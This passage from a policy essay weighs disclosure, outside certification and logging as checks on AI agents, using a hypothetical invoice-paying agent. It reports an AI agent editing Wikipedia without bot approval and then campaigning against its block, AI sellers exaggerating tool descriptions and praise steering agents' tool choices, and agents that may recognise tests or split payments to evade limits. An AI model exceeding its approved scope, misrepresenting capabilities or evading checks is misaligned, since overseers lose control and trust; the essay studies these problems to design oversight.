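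Mandatory disclosures can fail to inform because they leave out information that readers need. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who are relatively optimistic about transparency laws, give examples in *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, a chapter of their book *Full Disclosure*. American nutrition labelling exempted fast-food outlets and full-service restaurants, and pollution reporting exempted neighbourhood businesses that release some of the most dangerous toxins. Reports on contaminants in drinking water lacked comparable measures. A register of AI agents would have the same flaw for a bank if it recorded each owner's name but not the agent's payment limit.

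### Few people look

Economists have often defended standard contracts with the informed-minority hypothesis, which holds that a few careful buyers can protect everyone else because a seller in a competitive market would rather improve a bad term than lose those buyers. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tested whether there are enough careful buyers. They tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and recorded who opened the licence agreement. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers did, and most of those read only a small part of it.

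A minority that small gives other buyers almost no protection. Suppose a seller earns $50 on each sale and is considering a clause that would take another *g* dollars from each customer. A share *m* of shoppers reads the clause, and all of them walk away. The clause is still profitable when

(1 − *m*) × *g* > *m* × 50.

If two shoppers in 1,000 read a clause, the seller profits from it as long as it is worth more than about 10 cents per customer. If one in ten read it, the clause would have to be worth more than $5.56.

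Comparing terms online takes very little effort, so Bakos and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle is reading and understanding them. A public registry would make agents' declarations easier to find, but finding the terms was not the main problem for the shoppers they studied.

Licence agreements are long and dull, so they may be an unfair test of whether people read disclosures. Android's early permission screens were short, used standard wording and appeared before every installation. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of another 25. Of the survey respondents, 17.5% said they looked at permissions when installing an app, and 17% of the laboratory participants did look. Egelman (2012), a co-author, reported in a talk that 42% of the laboratory participants did not know that permissions existed.

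Even users who noticed the screen often did not understand it. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allow an app to do. But Felt and colleagues found that a minority of users knew about the warnings and understood them reasonably well.

An agent's permissions may be harder to interpret than an app's. "Access to the invoice mailbox" sounds harmless, but if other services send password-reset links to that address, the agent might be able to get into those services too. Even a short, clear notice also competes with all the others a person receives, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out. A finance manager who might read one agent's card carefully probably won't read forty.

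### What readers make of silence

Unraveling depends on readers who assume the worst about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a laboratory game to test whether people do this. The sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high.

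Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence. If receivers had treated silence as a 1, every sender with a higher number would have revealed it. But if a receiver guesses 2 whenever a sender stays silent, a sender with a 1 gains from silence and a sender with a 2 loses nothing. The withheld numbers then average between 1 and 1.5, so the receiver's guess is too high.

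Senders anticipated this. Their predictions of receivers' guesses were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions. Receivers needed repeated feedback to become sceptical enough.

A bank that deals with thousands of agents and tracks its losses gets such feedback, so it can press operators to fill in the payment limit on an agent's card. A small company choosing its first invoice agent lacks that feedback and may assume that an agent whose card has no payment limit doesn't need one. It probably can't put pressure on operators either.

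### How disclosure can make advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that a disclosure can leave its readers worse off than no disclosure. They asked people to estimate the value of coins in jars seen only briefly and from a distance, with advice from someone who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. In one version of the experiment, the estimators learned that their adviser profited from high estimates.

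Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16 per jar on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. People discounted the advice by about $3 more when the conflict was disclosed, which did not offset the extra $4 of exaggeration.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for why disclosure leads advisers to exaggerate more. Advisers may expect readers to discount their advice and inflate it to compensate, or they may feel that a warning entitles them to exaggerate. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), a follow-up by the same group, found support for both. An operator that has warned customers that its agent "may make mistakes" might likewise feel freer to release it before testing it fully. Whether operators react this way is unknown, because the experiments studied individuals giving advice, not companies releasing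 software.

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that many of these experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. Bias is usually harder to recognise in real advice, particularly in medicine. But real advisers also face repeat customers, professional norms and penalties, which short experiments often leave out and which may limit the harm.

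### Loan envelopes and restaurant grades

Some disclosures do change behaviour. Payday loans are small, expensive loans that borrowers agree to repay from their next wages but often renew instead. For *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2011) worked with a national payday lending chain that handed out loans in envelopes printed with different information. Their sample included 1,441 borrowers at 77 stores.

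J-PAL's *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States*, a summary by a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports how three envelopes, each showing different information, affected payday borrowing. The envelope that showed how the fees add up in dollars as a borrower keeps renewing reduced borrowing by $55 per pay cycle, or 23% of what the comparison group borrowed. It also reduced the take-up of new loans by 11% over the next four months. The envelope that compared the loan's annual interest rate with the rates on other kinds of credit reduced borrowing by $38 per pay cycle (16%), and the one that showed how long borrowers typically take to repay reduced it by $28 (12%).

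The envelope probably worked better than a licence agreement because borrowers had to handle it to get their money, and many would soon have to decide whether to renew. It also converted an abstract rate into dollars. Most of the borrowing still continued, and Bertrand and Morse take no position on whether better disclosure would be enough to solve the problem. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) cautions that lenders did not change their behaviour during the experiment. If a law required the envelopes, lenders could add new fees or play down the figures in their sales talk.

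The evidence on restaurant hygiene grades is more contested. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a grade of A, B or C from their latest inspection. In 2003, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores rose by about 5%, restaurants' revenue began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. For years, the grades were a standard example of a disclosure that worked.

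Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reanalysed the hospital admissions with more data and found no reliable evidence that the grades had reduced them. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before the grades began. Illness then fell sharply across the region, including in counties that had not changed their grading. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those counties, they found the same "effect". Better methods could not settle whether the grades reduced illness, because a few outbreaks account for most admissions and a substantial effect could easily go undetected.

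Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that their original conclusion still held after several checks. Admissions in Los Angeles fell markedly compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of the south. One would expect this pattern if the outbreak caused the change, but also if restaurants in neighbouring counties cleaned up too, for instance because they belonged to the same chains. The evidence that grades prevented illness is therefore weak, although it does not show that they failed.

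Higher inspection scores do not prove that restaurants are cleaner, because inspectors can become more generous. In *Fudging the nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A. In New York, a good score did little to predict how clean a restaurant would be at its next inspection. A registry that labeled almost every agent "low risk" would be just as uninformative, however prominently it displayed the label.

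Fung, Graham and Weil explain why some disclosures work. Their book compares 18 cases, including school performance and workplace hazards, according to The American Prospect. For a disclosure to work, according to the Transparency Policy Project, where they publish their research, the information must become part of how both users and disclosers routinely make decisions. A diner sees a restaurant's hygiene grade at the door while choosing where to eat, and a restaurant that loses diners has a reason to clean its kitchen. If either side does not respond, the disclosure has little effect. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) gives the example of calorie counts on American menus, which lawmakers intended to influence both restaurants and their customers.

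For the invoice agent, this suggests putting the declared limit where someone already makes a decision. A bank employee opening an account for the agent could see "largest single payment: $500" beside the box where they set the account's limit. If the bank approved agents with lower limits more quickly, operators would notice and adjust their declarations. Filing the same statement in a public database probably wouldn't influence the employee or the operator.

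### Readers who are not customers

Defenders of disclosure also argue that critics have studied the wrong readers. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* says that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach by ignoring many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Journalists, regulators, consumer groups and rival companies can use a document even if no customer opens it. They have more time and expertise than a shopper, and often a strong motive to find problems.

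An informed minority of two readers in 1,000 has little effect on a seller if they can only shop elsewhere, but one journalist who publishes a bad clause can reach the other 998. In *Fudging the nudge*, Ho argues for publishing detailed inspection data so that intermediaries such as journalists can test whether a food-safety programme works and explain the results to the public. He quotes the legal scholar Samuel Issacharoff's call for regulation that promotes "a market for intermediaries".

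Disclosure can work better when an intermediary shows people the information as they make a decision. San Francisco already published restaurant hygiene scores, and *Digitizing Disclosure* examines what happened when they also appeared on the review website Yelp, where people were choosing restaurants. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% compared with the others. The researchers then added a warning only for restaurants with serious violations, which reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that had received a warning were also less likely to get a second one.

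Disclosure can work even if no one reads it, because an operator has to find out what an agent's permissions are before writing them down. A company that discovers its invoice agent has the finance director's access rights may remove them before anyone outside asks.

The argument from intermediaries holds only if they can download declarations in bulk and compare them, which private system prompts and cards in company directories do not allow. Intermediaries also need evidence about how agents behave. The hygiene scores on Yelp came from inspectors who had visited the kitchens, but an agent's card usually contains only its provider's own account, so an intermediary that republishes it may spread a false claim.

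Money also limits which agents intermediaries examine. A journalist may investigate an agent used by millions of people, and a company may expose a competitor that takes its customers, but neither has much reason to examine the agent that processes invoices at one medium-sized company. Most such agents will have no intermediary unless reading and comparing declarations becomes very cheap.

### Software that reads every disclosure

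A language model can read thousands of declarations in full for a few dollars. This seems to answer much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument, since the worst failures in the studies above came from people who did not look at the disclosures. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on privacy documents, suggests that agents could read machine-readable disclosures and make consent decisions for their users. It also warns that such assistants could be unreliable because AI systems are opaque and tend to invent facts.

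An earlier, simpler version of this was P3P, a standard published in 2002 that let websites summarise their privacy practices in short codes. Microsoft's Internet Explorer read these codes automatically and used them to decide whether to accept a site's cookies, small files that can track a visitor. This avoided the problem of people skipping policies or misunderstanding legal phrases.

In *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected these codes from 33,139 websites and found errors on 11,176, about a third. Of the 100 most-visited sites, 48 used the codes and 21 of those had errors. Some errors were typing mistakes, but thousands of sites used identical invalid codes that other people had recommended as a way around the browser's blocking. Some codes included strings that had no meaning in the standard.

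The trick worked because the browser, by default, rejected cookies from outside companies that supplied no codes but left cookies unblocked for 98% of the sites with invalid codes. The standard also treated a missing code as a statement that the site did not engage in that practice, so a site that left out every code for types of data was in effect claiming to collect none. These rules gave websites a reason to supply a declaration but no reason to make it true or complete.

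Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, but by 2010 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, had not acted against any company over a deceptive machine-readable policy. Leon and colleagues concluded that users could not rely on these policies unless regulators enforced them.

Language models can read ordinary text, so they can find problems that Internet Explorer could not. *Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025) tested models on finding unfair clauses in terms of service. Models trained for the task did best overall, but general-purpose models given only an instruction also caught a large share of the unfair clauses.

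In *Privacy Washing*, Brackin (2026) used models to look for contradictions within privacy policies. For example, a policy might promise "we do not sell your personal information" in one section and describe giving customer details to advertisers in another. Three models voted on each suspected contradiction, confirming at least one contradiction in 15 (12%) of 123 company policies collected in 2026. A later run with different models and a looser filter raised this to 20%. Brackin did not compare the models' verdicts with those of human experts, so some of these contradictions may not be real. The filters may also have missed others.

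Such a policy would mislead a shopper who reads only the promise, but a model that reads every section might find the contradiction. This method works only when the policy discloses the practice somewhere. If it doesn't, nothing in the text contradicts the promise, and researchers have to look at what the software does. Brackin cites a 2020 study, PoliCheck, that compared Android apps' data flows with their policies and found inconsistencies in up to 42.4% of the apps.

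The invoice agent's declaration has the same limitation. A model could detect that "payments under $500" conflicts with a later sentence about paying annual insurance premiums. If someone tells it to check, it could also detect that "assists with accounts payable" sets no limit. But it cannot determine from the declaration whether the payment system would accept a $5,000 payment.

### Agents that choose by description

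Tool descriptions also become advertising when agents use them to choose between tools. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of tools that worked identically, but added a sentence to one tool's description calling it "the most effective function for this purpose" and telling the model to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78% of cases and the original in 11%. When several edits were combined, the edited tool was used more than 11 times as often as the original. The models read both descriptions every time, but the added sentence contained nothing to help them judge which tool was better.

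In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) separated praise, such as "a world-class weather forecast tool", from claims that a reader could check, such as a forecast grid of 9 km. When two small OpenAI models chose between tools, adding four kinds of praise raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. A checkable specification helped about as much as a single superlative. This is a problem for the theory of unraveling, because an honest provider gains little by publishing a measurement if "world-class" works as well.

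Praise also led agents to choose tools that could not do the job, but only when the problem was a numerical limit. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. When the tool's limit was too small for the task, four kinds of praise raised GPT-5.4-nano's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51%. In the worst case, a user needed to handle a 300 MB file and the tool accepted files only up to 5 MB. The model chose it in 80% of trials with praise and 50% without.

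A payment limit is also a number, and an agent that needs to pay a €1,900 bill might have to compare that amount with a limit in dollars while reading that the payment service is "trusted by leading finance teams". Larger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, and Wang describes the results as provisional. But in a separate exploratory test, all five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, preferred sales language to a neutral description.

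The format of the listing made a large difference. When limits appeared in ordinary sentences, GPT-5.4-nano chose the capable tool in 84% of trials without praise and 49% with it. When they appeared in separate fields, the figures were 88% and 75%. Wang recommends that registries show limits as fields and hide sales text from agents. Wang also recommends randomising the order of listings, because the two OpenAI models chose the first of two identical listings far more often than the second. A general warning in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners changed the choices of only one model in five.

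Wang wrote the descriptions for these experiments, whereas Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, let AI agents write them and compete for customers. They took ten real data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram, and first tested each one on every target to establish which questions it could answer. On each platform, ten seller agents then rewrote their tools' descriptions over 19 rounds. Buyer agents, Claude Code and Codex, saw only the descriptions and chose a tool for each of 360 questions per round.

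Each seller knew what its tool returned, and its only objective was to be selected more often. The instructions did not mention honesty or exaggeration. Under all five seller models, descriptions came to claim more than the tools could deliver, though the extent varied greatly. The table shows the Amazon results.

| | Vendors' original descriptions | After rewriting by four of the seller models | After rewriting by Gemini 3.8 Flash |
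|---|---|---|---|
| Data fields claimed that the tool usually fails to return, per description | 0.4 | 0.9 to 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Choices that went to the most capable tool | About 63% | 21% to 70% | 11% |
| Questions that the chosen tool could answer | 87% to 89% | At most 7 points lower than before | 29% to 31% |

With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, buyers ended up answering hardly more questions than the 28% they would have answered by picking tools at random. The sellers copied the most popular descriptions until the tools looked alike. Across both platforms, buyers then chose the first tool in the list for 61% to 79% of questions. One tool, a database of seller contacts, could answer none of the Amazon questions, but buyers chose it in rounds when its description presented it as a product-data tool.

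This is close to Crawford and Sobel's cheap talk. The buyers read every description, so inattention could not explain their failure, and more careful reading would not have revealed which seller was telling the truth. But the other four models' descriptions named more of the data that the tools did return, and buyers' success ended higher than it began in 11 of those 16 markets. Specific descriptions are therefore useful when sellers show some restraint, though here the restraint came from the models, not from the market.

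In a shorter test, a one-sentence instruction to claim only what their tools returned reduced the Gemini sellers' exaggeration to a mild level. But a vendor that benefits from exaggeration can leave that instruction out. Tang and colleagues suggest that the marketplace instead show records of what each tool returned beside its description. A bank could similarly show the invoice agent's largest payment to date next to the limit its operator declared.

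## Studies of checking: what changes when someone else verifies a declaration

Checking a declaration means comparing it with what the software does. App stores ask for declarations but check very little. Pollution control, defence contracting and Wikipedia offer evidence on how to organise checks and how they go wrong.

### App privacy labels

Since December 2020, Apple has asked developers to fill in a privacy label for each app, and Google introduced similar labels for Android apps in 2022. Apple's label has fixed fields for 32 kinds of data, such as precise location, and six purposes, such as analytics or third-party advertising. These fields prevent developers from using vague wording, but Apple says it has not verified the developers' answers.

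*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared apps' privacy labels with what the apps do. Apple counts data as collected only if it leaves the device, so to check a label the researchers had to run the app and watch its network traffic. They had gathered 366,685 apps, far too many to run, so they looked for a sample among apps that used sensitive phone functions and apps whose labels disagreed with their own privacy policies.

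Of the 5,102 fully tested apps, 3,423 (67%) had labels that did not match their data flows. Of these, 3,281 sent out data that their labels omitted entirely. Labels for 1,628 apps gave the wrong purposes, and labels for 677 gave only some of the purposes. An app could have several kinds of error. Because the selection favoured apps that already looked suspicious, the rate for the whole store is probably lower.

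Many of the developers may not have known that their labels were false. Apps often contain ready-made code from advertising and analytics companies, and Apple holds the developer responsible for disclosing what that code collects. Xiao and colleagues read the guides that 18 of these companies gave developers for filling in the label, and found 14 of them incomplete, wrong or vague. Code from one company, Flurry, collected precise location in 76 apps, but Flurry's guide did not list location as data to declare, so a developer who followed it would have published a false label. A wrong tool description can mislead an agent's operator in the same way.

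Audits of Google's labels also found widespread errors. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study of nearly 5,000 Android apps in which 81% misrepresented their data practices. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026), which reviews earlier audits, reports that some developers declared too little and others too much. It also cites evidence that an app's labels in the two stores frequently disagree. When they do, at least one label must be wrong if the app behaves the same way on both kinds of phone. These audits used different samples and definitions of an error, so their error rates don't show which store's labels are more accurate.

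App stores get developers to make declarations. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026), which compared Spanish apps' policies and labels with their network traffic, found privacy policy links for 2,607 of 2,611 apps and had labels to examine for 2,441. By contrast, only about one in eight of the skills that Pandey and colleagues examined listed any tools. A store can get declarations by requiring them, but the audits suggest that it has to do more to make them true.

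Even a good audit of this kind covers only part of what an app does. Xiao and colleagues did not check whether a company links the data it collects to a person's identity, because that usually happens on the company's own servers. This problem is worse for AI agents, since operators often run the whole agent on their own servers.

### When the factory pays its own auditor

An obvious remedy is to make operators hire an outside certifier. The High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat did this for industrial pollution in 1996 by ordering factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

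The system's formal safeguards were sensible. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

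Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested reformed audits with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the reformed audits for two years and left the other 240 under the old rules.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
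| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% |
| What accuracy earned | Nothing extra | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the last |

Random assignment stopped plants from choosing a lenient auditor. Central payment meant that an auditor's income no longer depended on the result, and it covered the cost of taking real measurements. The colleges made unannounced repeat visits, called back-checks, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.

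Checking one report in five can make cheating risky. If an auditor falsifies ten reports and each has an independent 20% chance of a back-check that would expose it, the auditor has about an 89% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

To set the second year's pay, Duflo and colleagues calculated a score for each pollutant:

(auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings.

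They averaged these scores separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks scored 0, and one who underreported pollution scored below 0.

Under the old rules, auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations below the true levels, and many fell just under the legal limit. About 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the limit, and the reforms cut such false reports by 80%. The 29% figure comes from unannounced measurements at a sample of plants chosen partly to cover audit firms working under both systems.

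Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules in the same year. The safeguards on paper had applied to these firms all along, but the firms too reported more truthfully under the new rules. The reforms are therefore unlikely to have worked merely by attracting more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, which fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. More honest reports led plants to pollute less because their operators had reason to expect the regulator to act on what was reported.

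Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. With back-checks alone, for instance, plants would still choose their auditors, so auditors would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. They caution that the results may not hold in other industries or countries.

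A certifier paid by agent operators would have much the same incentives as Gujarat's auditors under the old rules. The invoice agent's operator could ask several certifiers which tests they run and hire the one whose tests are easiest. A registry could instead assign certifiers at random, pay them from registration fees and have a second laboratory repeat a fifth of their tests.

Linking certifiers' pay to accuracy would be harder than in Gujarat because agents behave somewhat randomly. If an agent breaks its limit in 1% of runs, a certifier who runs it 300 times will see three violations on average, but usually anywhere from one to five. One disagreement with the second laboratory would therefore be weak evidence that the certifier was inaccurate, and the registry would have to average over many agents before cutting a certifier's pay.

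Advance notice also weakens checks. Auditors in Gujarat scheduled their visits under both the old and new rules, so a plant could run its filters properly for the day. Similarly, an operator that knows the date of a test could switch to a stronger model or a more cautious prompt. The agent might also recognise the test on its own.

### Defence contractors that score themselves

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, spent years preparing to replace contractors' scoring of their own cybersecurity with outside assessment, then suspended the change four months before it was due. The department relies on about 200,000 private companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information must meet 110 security requirements. A company scores 110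 if it meets them all and loses points for each one it misses, down to a minimum of −203.

In January 2021, MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company with army and air force contracts, reported a score of 104. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP had in effect reported losing 6 points out of a possible 313, when it should have reported losing 252.

The company did not correct its score until June 2023, 11 months after the consultant's finding and three months after the government served a subpoena about its cybersecurity. In March 2025, MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations that it had violated the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company also admitted that it had not fully implemented all the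 required controls until February 2023. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *For Better or MORSE* (2025), described the settlement as the first under the Act based on a contractor's failure to update its own score promptly after a lower outside assessment.

The consultant found the error and reported it to MORSECORP, but the government's system kept showing a score of 104. Gujarat's auditors sent their reports to the regulator as well as the plant. A certifier that tests AI agents would need a similar duty to send its results directly to the registry or bank that relies on them. Otherwise, an operator could pay for a test, dislike the result and leave its declaration unchanged.

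A private person brought the lawsuit that led to the settlement and received $851,000 of the money. The False Claims Act lets people sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers, which raises the chance of detection where outsiders can see very little. For example, an employee may know that the invoice agent's login also gives access to payroll, which a bank could not learn from the agent's card. These rewards only help expose cases that an insider notices and is willing to report, so MORSECORP's score is weak evidence of how inaccurate the average contractor's score was.

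In 2019, the department's inspector general reported that contractors did not consistently implement the required protections. The department responded in 2020 by creating the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it simplified in 2024. The revised rules still let companies with less sensitive information assess themselves. Companies with sensitive defence information needed an assessment by an accredited private organisation every three years, and government staff would assess those with the most critical information. The self-assessment stage began in November 2025, and private assessments were due to follow on 10 November 2026.

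On 13 July 2026, the Department of War suspended that second phase and all later ones. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) cited "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" as the reason and announced a 60-day review. Self-assessments and some checks by government staff stayed in force. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, reported that officials were also told to remove the outside assessments from solicitations and, eventually, from existing contracts.

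The department had earlier estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency, estimated that certification could cost a small firm as much as $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The higher figure may include the company's preparation. Assessors were also scarce. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported in May that, according to experts, the programme had around 100 assessors and needed thousands.

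More than half of the over 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the review's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October.

The Cyber AB, the body that accredits CMMC's assessors, told the department that there was "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification" and that self-assessment had already failed. The Cyber AB would lose much of its role if the department agreed with its critics, but the inspector general's findings support its claim that self-assessment had failed.

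Universities that do military research took a different view. In *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026), EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, argued that managing and documenting compliance often costs more than the security measures themselves. It also warned that relying on self-assessment and the False Claims Act would expose even careful institutions to lawsuits, and asked for protection for those that had followed published guidance in good faith. Organisations that would have to sign the statements were thus raising the same objection to strict liability.

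For now, honest self-scoring depends more on the threat of liability. *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, points out that the pause does not reduce liability for false self-scores and may increase the risk, because these scores are once again the main check.

The suspended phase would not have been a clean test of independent checking, because contractors would have chosen and paid their own assessors, much as factories did under Gujarat's old rules. The assessors would have had accreditation to lose, but Gujarat's auditors also had certificates to lose.

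### Bots on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers have checked self-declared scopes for many years, at very little cost. On the English-language site, anyone who wants to run a bot, a program that edits without a person approving each change, must first file a public request. It names the operator and describes the task, how often the bot will run and roughly how many pages it will edit. The Bot Approvals Group, made up of experienced volunteers, questions the operator and usually orders a short trial, often of a few dozen edits. Anyone can inspect the results before the group decides whether to approve the bot.

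Approval covers only the task in the request. An operator who wants the bot to do something substantially different has to file a new request. Administrators can block a bot that has no approval, exceeds its approval or malfunctions.

The system takes little effort to run because Wikipedia publishes every edit, with the account that made it and the text before and after. If a bot approved to repair broken links starts rewriting sentences, any reader can see the extra changes and compare them with the approved task. The tasks are usually narrow enough that two people would agree on whether an edit belongs. If it doesn't, an editor can restore the old text in seconds, so a mistake the trial missed rarely does lasting damage.

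The invoice agent has none of these advantages. Outsiders can't see its payments, "accounts payable" covers many actions, and money sent to a fraudster may never come back. Wikipedia's experience also has no comparison group, so it can't show how much worse unapproved bots would have behaved without rules.

In early March 2026, the system encountered a much less predictable kind of software, an AI agent using the account TomWikiAssist. The agent had written several articles and edited others. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* lists articles on Long Bets, Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight among its work. According to the news site ForkLog, a suspicious volunteer asked the account about itself, and the agent replied that it was an AI. Another editor, Ilyas Lebleu, then blocked it indefinitely for running bot scripts without approval.

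The agent later published blog posts objecting to its treatment and filed a conduct complaint against human editors, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. But Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* reports that in one post the agent acknowledged that the block followed Wikipedia's policies and that it had not filed for approval.

Lebleu only had to show that the approval was missing, which anyone could confirm on the public list. There was no need to show that the articles were inaccurate or that the agent had caused harm. A bank or registry with the same rule could refuse an undeclared agent without proving that it was dangerous.

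The rule works only once someone knows that an account is automated. Lebleu told reporters that the editors had been lucky, because this agent was open about being one and others have reasons to hide it. Later that month, Wikipedia's editors adopted a stricter guideline on AI-written text, proposed by Lebleu. It still lets editors use AI to suggest refinements to their own writing if they review the changes. Lebleu gave the pace of agents as one reason for the change, saying in Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that one could "run wild 24 hours per day". Volunteers who read edits in their spare time could fall behind a few such accounts, even with complete logs.

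### What a checker of AI agents would need

To check the invoice agent's declaration, a certifier would first need the agent's full configuration, including the model and its exact version, the system prompt, the tools, the harness, the access rights of the agent's login and the settings of the payment system. Qu and colleagues' results showed that naming the model alone is not enough.

The certifier can check claims about permissions by reading the configuration, without any testing. The certifier could also print a digital fingerprint of the configuration on the certificate, a short code that changes whenever any of the files does. A bank could then compare it with the current fingerprint to see whether the operator has changed anything. This works only if the bank gets the current fingerprint from a system that the operator cannot easily falsify, and if the model's developer does not alter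 the model while keeping its name.

For commitments, the certifier also needs records of what the agent did. An agent can violate a commitment and still finish the task, and checking outcomes alone missed about half of the violations in ScopeBench. The agent's own log may be incomplete, so records from the systems that received its actions, such as the bank's payment system and the mail server, are better evidence. Because these records come from real work, they avoid the problems of agents recognising tests and operators preparing for them.

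A simple program can search every payment for amounts of $500 or more, so people need to read only a random sample of the records for violations that are harder to define, such as a $1,900 bill that the agent paid in four parts. Unlike Wikipedia's edits, these records contain bank details and private correspondence, so the operator would probably show them only to a certifier with a duty of confidentiality. The public would have to trust the certifier's report, which makes back-checks more important.

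Even complete records don't help if reviewers disagree about what the scope allows. Reviewers in ScopeBench often disagreed, even though the researchers had written the scopes for a test. With a scope like "payments under $500", reviewers could disagree about whether it includes tax, covers a payment that the agent schedules and then cancels, or applies to two bills that a supplier sends on the same day.

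A registry could find such gaps before it accepts a declaration by asking two people to judge the same records separately. Because violations are rare, the reviewers could agree on most records and still disagree about which ones are violations. Suppose each marks 10 of 100 records as violations, but only five of those records are the same. They agree on 90 records overall, but on only five of the 15 that at least one of them marked. The operator should rewrite the clauses that the reviewers interpreted differently in the other ten.

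A certificate also goes out of date quickly. If the operator changes the model, a tool or the prompt every two months, a yearly check describes the running agent for only two months out of 12, and a check on CMMC's three-year cycle for only two out of 36. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said CMMC should focus less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media.

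Wikipedia requires new approval for a new task, and a registry could similarly require a new test after any change to the model, tools, permissions or system prompt. Much of this testing could be automatic, with the operator's platform rerunning a few hundred sample invoices, including some the operator has never seen, and sending the results to the certifier. But the supplier of a payment tool may change its code without the operator's knowledge, just as Flurry's code could collect location data that app developers had not declared. The certifier would therefore have to keep sampling payment records between tests.

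Checking costs money, and CMMC's costs and shortage of assessors show how easily an ambitious checking programme can lose political support. Full checks make most sense for agents whose mistakes are expensive and hard to reverse. If the bank enforces the invoice agent's $500 limit, the certifier can concentrate on whether the agent splits large bills or pays suppliers that don't exist.

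## Securities markets: evidence on liability for misstatements

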